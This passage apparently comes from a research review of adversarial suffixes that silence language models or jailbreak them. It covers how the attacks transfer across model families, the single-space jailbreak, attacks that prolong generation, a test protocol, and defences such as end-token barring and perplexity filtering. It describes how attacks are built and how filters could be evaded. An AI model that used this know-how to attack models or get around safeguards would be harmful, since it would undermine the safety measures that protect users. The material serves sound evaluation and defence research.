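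The last condition would provide a "stopping direction", which is the average state where the model normally ends its turn minus the average state where it continues. If the silencing suffix works through the model's normal process for ending a turn, it should move the state in this direction much more than the other two suffixes do. Removing the direction should restore the answer, and adding it without a suffix should silence the model.

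In this test, a shared direction would be informative only in earlier layers, where the prediction is not yet fixed. In the last layer, the logits come directly from the state, so any state that makes the end token likely has to resemble other states that do.

Copying states between runs could then show where the effect arises. Suppose the end token's log-odds are −11 for an instruction alone and 3 with the silencing suffix. If copying the output of a few attention heads from the run with the suffix into the run without it raises the log-odds from −11 to −4, those heads account for half of the 14-unit shift. Copying the same heads' output from a run with a random suffix should have little effect.

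## Do these effects carry over from one model family to another?

Researchers found most of the inputs described so far by searching on one model, then tested them on that same model. For another family, such as Qwen or Gemma, we would need to know whether the same string works, whether the same search method finds a new string that works, and whether the model is about as likely to stop on an ordinary prompt, since that affects how far an input must shift its distribution. A search method could work on every model even if each string it finds works only on the model used in the search.

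### Silencing texts on related models

Zhao and colleagues edited texts to make a model return nothing, then gave the texts edited for each of their three models to the other two. The table shows the end token's probability on the receiving model. For the short prompts, this is an average that weights the nine categories equally.

| Edited for | Read by | Short prompts, average | Short prompts, range across categories | 40-token passages | 120-token passages |
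|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | LLaMA | 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Guanaco | LLaMA | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Vicuna | Guanaco | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA | Guanaco | 0.24 | 0.12 to 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Guanaco | Vicuna | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| LLaMA | Vicuna | 0.32 | 0.13 to 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

For comparison, short prompts edited for the same model that read them averaged 0.42 on LLaMA, 0.50 on Guanaco and 0.88 on Vicuna. Transfer therefore causes a loss for every pair of models, and the loss is largest when texts edited for Vicuna are given to LLaMA. Longer passages transferred better than shorter ones.

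The paper's tables can mislead about the size of the loss. According to the text, the "PSR" row gives results on the model for which the prompts were edited, but it actually gives the reading model's results on prompts edited for the reading model itself. This makes the loss look too small when LLaMA reads writing prompts edited for Vicuna. The end token's probability seems to fall from 0.53 to 0.07, but it fell from 0.97. The loss looks too large when Vicuna reads writing prompts edited for LLaMA, because the probability seems to fall from 0.97 to 0.41 when it really fell from 0.53.

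Zhao and colleagues don't report the end token's probability on the unedited texts, so we can't tell how much of each value comes from the edits. Results from PEZ, an older method that altered prompts about as heavily with little success, can serve as a rough baseline. When PEZ prompts were tested on the model they were edited for, the end token's probability averaged 0.03 on LLaMA and Guanaco and 0.06 on Vicuna. All six transferred results are higher, although texts edited for Vicuna exceed the PEZ average on LLaMA by only 0.04.

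Texts edited for Vicuna transferred worst. Vicuna's end token often ranked second or third before any editing, so the search may have succeeded with replacements too weak to trigger the end token in a model that initially ranks it lower.

Optimising on two models at once improved transfer to a third. Zhao and colleagues averaged the losses of two models and tested the result on the third. On short prompts, the end token's probability averaged 0.23 on LLaMA, 0.28 on Guanaco and 0.44 on Vicuna. They report a gain of 0.11 over the average of the two single-model results. Over the better of the two, the gain is between 0.04 and 0.12. The average is still the fairer comparison for an author who can't know in advance which model will transfer better.

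None of this is transfer between families, because Vicuna and Guanaco are both fine-tuned from LLaMA and share a vocabulary and an end token. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to construct one text that silences models with different tokenizers, and they leave the problem to future work.

### Jailbreak suffixes across families

Researchers have tested transfer between families much more often with jailbreak suffixes. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, used GCG to optimise 20-token suffixes and tried them on 13 open models. Suffixes optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco worked on some other models but had no effect on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-chat and one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes also failed to transfer within the Llama-2 chat family, between the 7B and 13B models.

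The Llama-2 result is weaker evidence against transfer than it looks. Suffixes optimised on the 13-billion-parameter version raised that model's own rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average, so there was little effect to transfer to other models.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models rather than relying on a few searches. They found that suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B worked better on Qwen-2.5-3B than Qwen's did on Llama. They describe Llama as the more strongly safety-trained of the two, so the pattern resembles the one for silencing, where texts edited for the easiest model transferred worst. Suffixes that moved the internal state further against the refusal direction were also more likely to transfer. That finding is weak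 evidence about silencing, which doesn't depend on suppressing a refusal, but a similar study could test whether movement along a stopping direction predicts which silencing inputs transfer.

Transfer results also need a comparison with random text. In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) took GCG suffixes from the smallest Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in their study and tried them on ten others from the same three families. They added the same affirmative opening to the GCG suffixes and to strings of random characters. The GCG suffixes had an average success rate of about 37% and the random strings about 34%, with the GCG suffixes doing better on six models and the random strings on four. Without the random strings, a reader could have taken the 37% for successful transfer.

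### One added space

In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) used no optimisation, which avoids the problem of weak searches. They added one space after the end of the chat template, directly before where the model's response starts. The table shows how often nine of the models gave a harmful response to 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Nothing added | Space added |
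|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 22% | 79% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 37% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

Lin and colleagues counted a response as harmful if it contained none of the refusal phrases on a list, so an empty response or gibberish would also count. They checked 80 responses by hand and found the label correct for 74, so the rule is accurate enough to support the large differences in the table but not small ones such as Llama-3's.

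Ordinary users of a chat service cannot add this space, because the service's software writes the end of the template. Lin and colleagues present adding the space as a way to probe models rather than a practical attack. Some services let a developer supply the start of the response, which allowed a similar test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo. A space didn't increase harmful responses from either model, but other single characters raised the rate to as much as 33% for Claude and 58% for GPT-3.5.

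#### What the space did to the predictions

The researchers also compared the most probable first tokens with and without the space. In the models that the space affected, the two lists shared few tokens. For Llama-2 and Llama-3, the top 100 tokens were almost identical. However, a large shift in the distribution did not always change the model's behaviour much. MPT's lists were among the least similar, yet its rate of harmful responses rose by only six points.

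Comparing lists is also a coarse measure, because a token can fall from a probability of 90% to 0.1% and remain among the top 100. The comparison doesn't show whether the end token was on either list.

An earlier version of the paper, by Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), gives one example with probabilities. Adding the space after a request to Falcon-7B raised the probability of a line break from 64.7% to 86.9% and replaced the other two tokens listed. The three probabilities in each list sum to about 100%, so they were probably rescaled to cover only the top three tokens, not the whole distribution.

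#### The explanation from pretraining

Lin and colleagues trace the effect to the way tokenizers treat spaces. Most words have a token that includes the space before them, so a space is rarely a token of its own. The researchers tokenized 10,000 web texts and checked what followed these lone spaces. It was a number at least 96% of the time for five of the six tokenizers, and 53% of the time for Falcon's. They conclude that a lone space leads the model to predict a number, so it starts a numbered list instead of a refusal.

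The models' first tokens only partly support this. Without the space, none of the nine smaller models began a response with a number. Adding the space led Guanaco to do so for 98% of the requests, Mistral for 97% and Vicuna for 82%. The other six still never did, although some became much more likely to give a harmful response.

The explanation also doesn't account for Llama-2. Llama-2, Vicuna and Guanaco share a tokenizer, which shows the same pattern of spaces before numbers, yet the space made Vicuna and Guanaco answer every request and had no effect on Llama-2. The text that usually follows a space on the web may influence how a response begins once the model stops refusing, but something else must determine whether it stops.

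One possible reason Llama-2 didn't switch to numbers is that the researchers added a space it would have produced anyway. In the paper's figures, Llama-2 always began its response with a space when they added nothing, and always with a word when they had already supplied the space. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral also normally began with a space and still switched to numbers.

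#### Spaces elsewhere in the prompt

A space seems to matter much less in the middle of a prompt. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models open survey questions, such as their occupation or city of residence, 200 times each. Varying the spacing and punctuation of the questions barely changed the entropy of the answers. In a repeat of the experiment, such changes raised entropy by an average of 0.02, while paraphrases raised it by 1.01. The tasks are very different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the tokens directly before the response have unusual influence.

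### Running the same search on another model

Attack methods have carried over better than specific adversarial strings, at least for over-long generation. Li, Liu and colleagues ran the attack in LoopLLM on 12 chat-tuned models, and it worked to some degree on all of them. Chatter Attack lengthened the responses of all three reasoning models it was tested on. Both effects varied greatly in size between models.

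*ThinkTrap* (2025) extends this to hosted models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a search that needs only the length of each response. The search adjusts a list of 20 numbers, which a fixed random matrix expands into 20 token embeddings. It replaces each embedding with the nearest token from an open model's vocabulary, sends the resulting prompt to the target and moves towards lists that produced longer responses. It therefore doesn't need the target's tokenizer.

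The researchers ran this search separately on eight models from several developers and report that it did better than four other methods on seven of them. On Llama 3.2, another method found longer outputs when the search budget was very small. The 4,096-token limit makes these results hard to compare with other results, because a reasoning model can nearly reach it without an attack, as QwQ-32b did on MathQA.

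The search failed on Llama 2 and many other early models, and the researchers say this is because those models can't write long responses. But Geiping and colleagues made the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 write more than 6,000 tokens on average, which contradicts that explanation for this model. A more likely reason is that the search didn't use gradients, which made it harder to prolong the model's output.

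The triggers in *DRAINCODE* (2026) also had some effect on other models. They are hidden in code that a programming assistant retrieves, and they make the assistant add unnecessary code to its answer. The attack still worked, but less well, when the researchers had no access to the target model's internals. They tested only four models.

The method has a much narrower record for silencing models with text, limited to LLaMA-2, the original LLaMA and two models derived from it. Only the speech experiments, on Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech, silenced language models from other developers.

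### How much the starting distributions differ

The outcome of a given shift also depends on where a model starts. Li and Liu measured one such starting point, the difference between the logit of a refusal's first token and the highest logit among a set of affirmative openings:

gap = z_refusal − z_affirmative

One study measured how far the refusal token's logit exceeds the affirmative token's at the first response position for harmful requests, using Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 235 billion parameters. The gap was between 2 and 4 for Llama models and larger for some others, including Qwen. A gap of 2 means the refusal token is about 7 times as probable as the affirmative one, and a gap of 4 means it is about 55 times as probable. The gap generally increased with the number of layers.

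This gap is a logit difference, so it ignores all other tokens. It also depends on which affirmative openings the researchers included, and a list that suits one model family may omit another's usual opening. Still, the gap shows why jailbreak results predict silencing poorly. An input has to overcome a gap of 2 to 4 to make a Llama model favour an affirmative opening, whereas Alpaca's end token would need about 11 more units of log-odds to reach a probability of one half.

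Other measurements show similar differences in ordinary use. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares three small models on a set of questions, some of them about events after the models' training data ended. All three answered 30% to 32% of the questions correctly. Of the questions about later events that each model failed to answer correctly, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5%, Qwen3-1.7B declined only about a third, and Gemma 2 2B was in between. Models with similar accuracy can therefore begin their responses to the same questions very differently.

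In the survey experiment, models differed greatly in how widely they spread their answers. On the occupation question, the entropy was 3.82 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B. This is the entropy of complete answers, not of the first token, so it can't replace a measurement of the stopping probability. But the spread could affect how often the empty response is the mode, as it did for Alpaca and Guanaco.

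Some internal features look similar across model families. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) used a linear formula to predict the length of a response from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the predictions were most accurate about halfway through the layers. All three models thus represent something about the length of the response before they write it. This doesn't mean that they represent it in the same direction, and a single string would have to exploit a shared direction to work on all of them.

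### Sources of difference between families

#### Tokenizer

A suffix passes from one model to another as text, and the second model's tokenizer may split it differently. For example, 16 chosen LLaMA tokens may become 20 Qwen tokens with different boundaries.

Different tokenizers also prevent the usual way of optimising on several models. GCG adds up the models' gradients for each possible replacement token, which makes sense only if each index refers to the same token in every vocabulary. Meade and colleagues could not combine Gemma or Starling with Llama-2 for this reason. A search could instead swap pieces of text and compare the models' losses directly, but it would not have gradients to guide its choice of replacements.

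#### End token

The end token that a silencing input promotes also differs between families. It is entry 2 in LLaMA's vocabulary and entry 100,257 in the GPT-4 tokenizer that Zhao and colleagues cite. Each model's final matrix has its own row for the end token, so an internal shift that favours stopping in one model need not do so in another. In families with several end tokens, it also matters which one the input promotes.

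#### Chat template

The template determines which tokens come directly before the response, and the single-character study shows how much one token there can matter. It also affects comparisons between base models, which have no official template. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) uses custom templates for these models, chosen because they gave the best output. The templates for Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 use control tokens, while the one for Llama 3.1 uses the plain words "User" and "Assistant". With these templates, part of any difference in stopping probabilities between the models could come from the formatting.

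#### Training

Models with the same tokenizer and architecture can still respond differently because of their training. Meade and colleagues found that models trained only on example answers were much easier to jailbreak than models also trained on comparisons between better and worse answers.

*Snare* (2026) isolates the effect of training more cleanly, because it compares models that share a tokenizer and an architecture. The researchers fine-tuned models to resist jailbreak suffixes using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. Suffixes optimised on an original model had almost no effect on its adapted version, while some suffixes optimised on the adapted models had a limited effect on the originals. Ordinary fine-tuning isn't designed to defeat such suffixes, so it may disrupt transfer much less, as the partial transfer among LLaMA, Vicuna and Guanaco suggests.

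### Newer open models

Searches found no published measurement of the end token's probability at the first response position for Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss or newer open models, and no text-based silencing experiment on any of them.

Measuring the missing baseline would take little compute. An open model needs to process each prompt only once, without generating a response, to give the probability of every end token. Reasoning models need two such measurements, one at the start of the output and one at the start of the visible answer. Testing whether a silencing string transfers only requires repeating the measurement with the string added. Finding a new string for each model takes much more compute, and nobody seems to have published the result of such a search for current open models.

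## How should a claimed effect be tested, and what reduces it?

Details of the set-up can change the result of a test. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran the same GCG jailbreak search against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several reasonable configurations. The success rate was 85% with the chat template from Hugging Face's library and 77% with the one Meta recommends. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced the 77% to 71%, and a run without a system prompt gave 47%.

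### A complete test

A test of the 16-token suffix could follow these steps:

1. **Fix the input.** Write the suffix as text, place it in the user's message, apply the maker's chat template and tokenize the whole conversation at once. Save every token number.
2. **Record the stop list.** Note every token and text string that ends generation.
3. **Choose new prompts.** Take, for example, 200 harmless instructions that the search did not use, preferably from a different collection. Include several system prompts and some long documents.
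4. **Run the controls.** Run each prompt with no suffix, with the claimed suffix, and with several random suffixes of the same length, drawn from the same permitted tokens.
5. **Measure the first step.** Add up the probabilities of all end tokens on the stop list and calculate the change in log-odds.
6. **Sample repeatedly.** Draw ten responses per prompt at a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded, then repeat at the maker's recommended settings. State the length limit and record why each response ended.
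7. **Report every length.** Plot the full distribution for each condition, and give the share of empty responses for each prompt.

Saving the token numbers matters because some suffixes are token sequences that no typed text can produce. *AdversariaLLM* reports a check of 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 GCG runs. A filter that tokenized the whole conversation caught 2% more of these sequences than earlier filters did, and this affected 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that earlier filters had accepted were impossible to type. With the saved numbers, readers can also see changes that a template makes automatically, such as inserting the current date.

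Software often processes prompts of different lengths together, which can change the output even with greedy decoding. Running prompts one at a time avoids this. For Llama 3.1 8B, a common batching implementation reproduced the 256-token responses from single runs 19% of the time, compared with 71% for the corrected version in *AdversariaLLM*.

The random suffixes have to go in the same position as the suffix being tested. When Manu and colleagues appended EOGen's prompts to ordinary instructions, 25.4% of LLaMA-2-7B's responses were at least as long as its context window, compared with 4.7% for the instructions alone. But they tested random words only as complete prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from optimisation rather than from adding any odd words after an instruction.

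Another control would be to shuffle the claimed suffix's tokens, which keeps its rare words and punctuation but changes their order. If the shuffled version silences the model just as often, the effect doesn't depend on that order.

### False positives

An empty reply can have causes other than an end token at the first step.

| Cause | Why it can look like silencing | How to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
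| Wrong chat template | The end token may mark the end of a plain text instead of a turn | Compare the saved tokens with the maker's format, and check that the model answers normally without the suffix |
| Hidden or stripped tokens | Software removes control tokens and blank characters before it displays the reply | Read the output as token numbers |
| Output filter | A separate classifier stops the reply | Record the stop reason, or run an open model without the filter |
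| Token limit | The model uses up its allowance before it writes any visible text | Record the stop reason and token count, then raise the limit |
| Refusal | The experimenter counts every reply without a useful answer | Count refusals separately from empty replies |
| Empty answer after reasoning | The answer field is empty although the model has reasoned at length | Inspect the reasoning or the number of reasoning tokens |

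Hidden tokens can also cause a test to miss a real effect. A blank character often belongs at a particular position in a model's token sequence, and converting the output to text can silently remove it. Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling one such token reduced a jailbreak's success rate on Llama-2-7B-chat by 28%. In a silencing test, the same mistake could make an experimenter read the end token's probability one position too late.

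Control tokens in the suffix cause a different error. Beyer and colleagues report that widely used GCG implementations often fail to filter them out. Such a suffix might close the user's turn or open a new one, so its effect would come from breaking the chat template. A hosted service that blocks control tokens in user text would prevent that effect.

Output filters are easy to overlook on hosted services. According to Anthropic's *handle streaming refusals*, a classifier can stop Claude 4 and later models while they are writing a response. The interface then gives "refusal" as the stop reason, with no explanatory message. If this happened before the first visible word, an experimenter who looked only at the text would see an empty response. Anthropic also tells developers to remove or change the refused turn before continuing, so each trial should start with a new conversation.

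Refusals need their own category, as in Li and colleagues' study of copied triggers. A program can identify an empty response from its tokens, but recognising a refusal requires judging its content, and automatic judges can differ. When Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million responses to jailbreak attempts, the attack success rates measured by the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence.

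An experimenter testing a reasoning model has to check both the reasoning and the final answer. Cui and colleagues found a "thinking-stopped" fault in DeepSeek-R1 that leaves the answer field empty, so anyone who saved only that field would wrongly conclude that the model had produced no output.

### First-token probability and the outcome

A suffix can make the intended first token likely and still fail to produce the requested content. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, searched for suffixes that made Gemma-7B likely to begin its response with "Sure". After 1,000 search steps, the longest suffixes, at 60 tokens, had the lowest attack success rate, although "Sure" was less likely at another length. The researchers had often seen very long suffixes make a model answer an unrelated request, which it can do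 even when its response begins with "Sure".

A similar mismatch occurs without an attack. For multiple-choice questions, *My Answer is C* (2024) compares the option with the most probable first token to the answer that a chat model writes. The first-token choices heavily misrepresented the written answers. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers changed less than first-token choices when researchers altered the questions. The two methods were similarly robust only when they agreed, which was the case for just one tested model.

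An empty response avoids part of this problem because nothing can follow the end token. But the end token's first-step probability equals the share of empty responses only when the software samples at a temperature of 1 and excludes no tokens. Suppose the end token has a probability of 40%, and consider two ways of distributing the other 60%:

| The other 60% | Empty replies at temperature 1 | Empty replies at temperature 0.5 | Empty replies with greedy decoding |
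|---|---|---|---|
| One word has all of it | 40% | 31% | 0% |
| 60 words have 1% each | 40% | 96% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be sampled. At a low temperature, the same first-token score can therefore lead to an empty reply every time or never, depending on whether another token scores higher. The test should include sampled responses as well as probabilities, and success rates should be reported with the sampling settings used.

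### Sampling error

Counting responses introduces a different uncertainty. If the true rate of empty responses is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 50 trials, this probability is 5% when p is 5.8%:

(1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

If 50 trials produce no empty responses, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. That is more than 3,000 times Alpaca's typical rate on ordinary prompts. The upper limit is roughly 3/n after n trials with no empty responses, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 such trials, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

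Success rates near 50% are also less certain than they look. Beyer and colleagues give the example of 75 successes on 150 prompts, for which the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. With 150 prompts, a suffix that works on 55% of them is not clearly better than one that works on 45%.

Repeated samples from the same prompt add less information than samples from new prompts. Suppose a suffix always causes empty replies to 184 of 200 prompts and never to the other 16. Ten responses per prompt give 1,840 empty replies out of 2,000, or 92%. Treating all 2,000 as independent gives a margin of error of about one percentage point, but the margin should be about four because only the 200 prompts are independent. In over-generation tests by Manu and colleagues, most of the responses that reached the limit similarly came from a small share of the prompts.

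An experimenter also has to report how many attempts were allowed for each reported success. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of producing an empty response, the chance of at least one in 500 attempts is 99.3%. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend keeping results from many attempts separate from those for a single, finished prompt. A researcher who tries 20 suffixes should choose the best using one set of prompts and measure its success on another.

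### Barring the end token

The simplest remedy for silencing is to forbid the end token during the first few steps, which a minimum-length setting like vLLM's can do. The software removes the end token from the distribution and rescales the probability of every other token i:

new p_i = p_i / (1 − p_end)

If the end token has a probability of 95%, the other tokens share 5%, so the rescaling multiplies each of their probabilities by 20. If "The" had 3% and "Paris" 1%, they now have 60% and 20%. The order stays the same, and greedy decoding picks "The".

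Blocking the end token forces the model to respond, but the response may be poor. If the suffix raised only the end token's logit, the rescaled distribution is the same as it would have been without the suffix. If the suffix also changed other logits, the most probable remaining token may begin an answer to the wrong question. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by comparing the rescaled distributions with and without the suffix. To test whether the remedy works, the experimenter must also compare complete answers, for example by their accuracy on math problems.

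An unlikely first token does not always lead to a wrong answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* reports an experiment that forced models to begin with each of their 20 most probable first tokens. On school mathematics problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 model was almost as accurate with the lower-ranked tokens as with its usual one, while the corresponding base model became less accurate. These prompts contained no adversarial suffix, so the result shows only that a chat model can recover from an unusual first token when it can still use the question normally.

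Enforcing a minimum length requires barring every end token until that length is reached. Suppose the end-of-turn token has a probability of 0.95 and the end-of-document token 0.02. Barring only the first raises the second's probability to 0.40, so two in five responses are still empty. The model might also fill the first steps with spaces or line breaks, which would satisfy the minimum length but give the user nothing to read.

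A response can also end as soon as the software stops blocking the end token. If the software blocks it for five steps and the suffix then keeps the stopping probability at 50% at each step, 97% of responses will end within the next five tokens. Stahlberg and Byrne saw something similar in translation, where exact search favoured outputs just above the minimum length. Blocking the end token for longer would reduce the problem, but it would also force the model to pad answers that should be very short.

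Searches found no published test of this remedy against a silencing suffix. The closest evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1's thinking-stopped fault. Cui and colleagues could generally prevent it by starting the response with a single space, but not when they also put the attack text at the start of the response. Attackers can rarely write into a model's response, so one who knew about the remedy would more likely optimise for a refusal or for an end token at a later step. Targeting a later step would bring the same difficulties as truncation.

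### Retrying

Retrying takes few attempts if the end token's probability is moderate. At a probability of 0.50, four independent attempts give a 94% chance of at least one non-empty response. At 0.95, the same chance requires about 55 attempts. Retrying doesn't help with greedy decoding, because the same prompt should produce the same empty response each time.

When Claude returns an empty response that ends normally, Anthropic advises developers to add a new user message asking the model to continue, instead of retrying. According to a comment in the sample code of Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*, a plain retry won't work because Claude "already decided it's done". The page gives no success rates, and the advice concerns accidental empty responses, not optimised suffixes.

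Adding a message may still help against a suffix because it changes the text immediately before the response. Zhao and colleagues' edits to a protected passage had less effect when the passage was followed by requests that had not been used in making the edits. Their search could include such requests, but they tested this only with requests placed before the passage. Nobody has shown whether an adapted suffix would still work if followed by a message asking the model to continue.

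### Rewording the input

Small changes to the wording weakened Zhao and colleagues' protected texts. In 120-token passages edited for Vicuna, replacing a random 5% of the words with synonyms lowered the average end-token probability from 0.80 to 0.51, and replacing 20% lowered it to 0.25. Inserting random words lowered it to 0.51 at 5% and 0.27 at 20%.

These figures describe the first token, not the quality of the answers. Zhao and colleagues warn that heavy changes to the text lose information, but they did not measure how much worse the model's summaries or rewrites became. They also suggest splitting the text into smaller tokens than usual, which would keep its wording, but they give no results for it.

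Asking a language model to paraphrase the text could fail for a different reason, because the edits could also affect the paraphrasing model. Zhao and colleagues' edits stayed effective under new rewriting requests when the search had included similar ones, so the same model would probably produce no output when asked to paraphrase the text. A program that swaps or deletes words doesn't have this weakness, and a paraphrasing model from another family shouldn't either if the edits don't transfer to it.

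An attacker could adapt to simple rewording by averaging the loss over many randomly altered copies of the text. The success with rewriting requests suggests that this might work, but those requests left the protected text unchanged. Text that has to work across altered copies can't rely as much on particular combinations of words.

### Filtering improbable text

Optimised suffixes often look like gibberish, so a filter can reject input with high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns its tokens low probability. A short suffix is harder to detect when the filter averages over more text. Suppose ordinary text has a perplexity of 10 and a 16-token suffix has a perplexity of 10,000. Adding the suffix to a 20-token question raises the perplexity of the whole input to about 215, but adding it to a 500-token document raises it only to about 12. Checking short stretches of text separately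 would expose the suffix in both cases, but it would also flag more harmless names, code and unusual spellings.

Attackers can adapt to perplexity filters by searching for natural-looking text. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites jailbreak methods that had already bypassed the filters this way. For silencing, the nearest example is Zhao and colleagues' version with replacements from BERT, which made the text more fluent but changed its meaning. Zhao and colleagues argue that their edits are harder to detect than added suffixes, but they report no test against a filter.

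Kumar and colleagues propose erase-and-check, a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It removes up to 20 tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time, and gives each shortened version to a safety filter. If the filter flags any version, the method rejects the prompt. When an adversarial suffix is no longer than 20 tokens, one of the versions must be the original request without it, so the suffix can't hide a request that the filter would otherwise have caught. With Llama 2 as the filter, the method was guaranteed to detect 92% of harmful prompts, and it accepted 97% of safe ones.

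This guarantee doesn't cover silencing, because removing a silencing suffix from a harmless question leaves a harmless question. Kumar and colleagues also offer no guarantee against an attacker making a safe prompt look harmful. They argue that users have little reason to get their own prompts rejected, but a third party might have one if they could hide text in a document that someone else gives to the model.

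The erasing procedure could still serve as a test for silencing if the operator replaced the safety filter with a measurement of the end token's probability. A sudden fall in that probability as the operator erases tokens would suggest a silencing suffix. Testing for a suffix of up to 20 tokens would take 21 runs of the model. An attacker could respond by placing ordinary text after the adversarial tokens. Checking for inserted text anywhere in the prompt would take up to about 20 runs for each token in the prompt.
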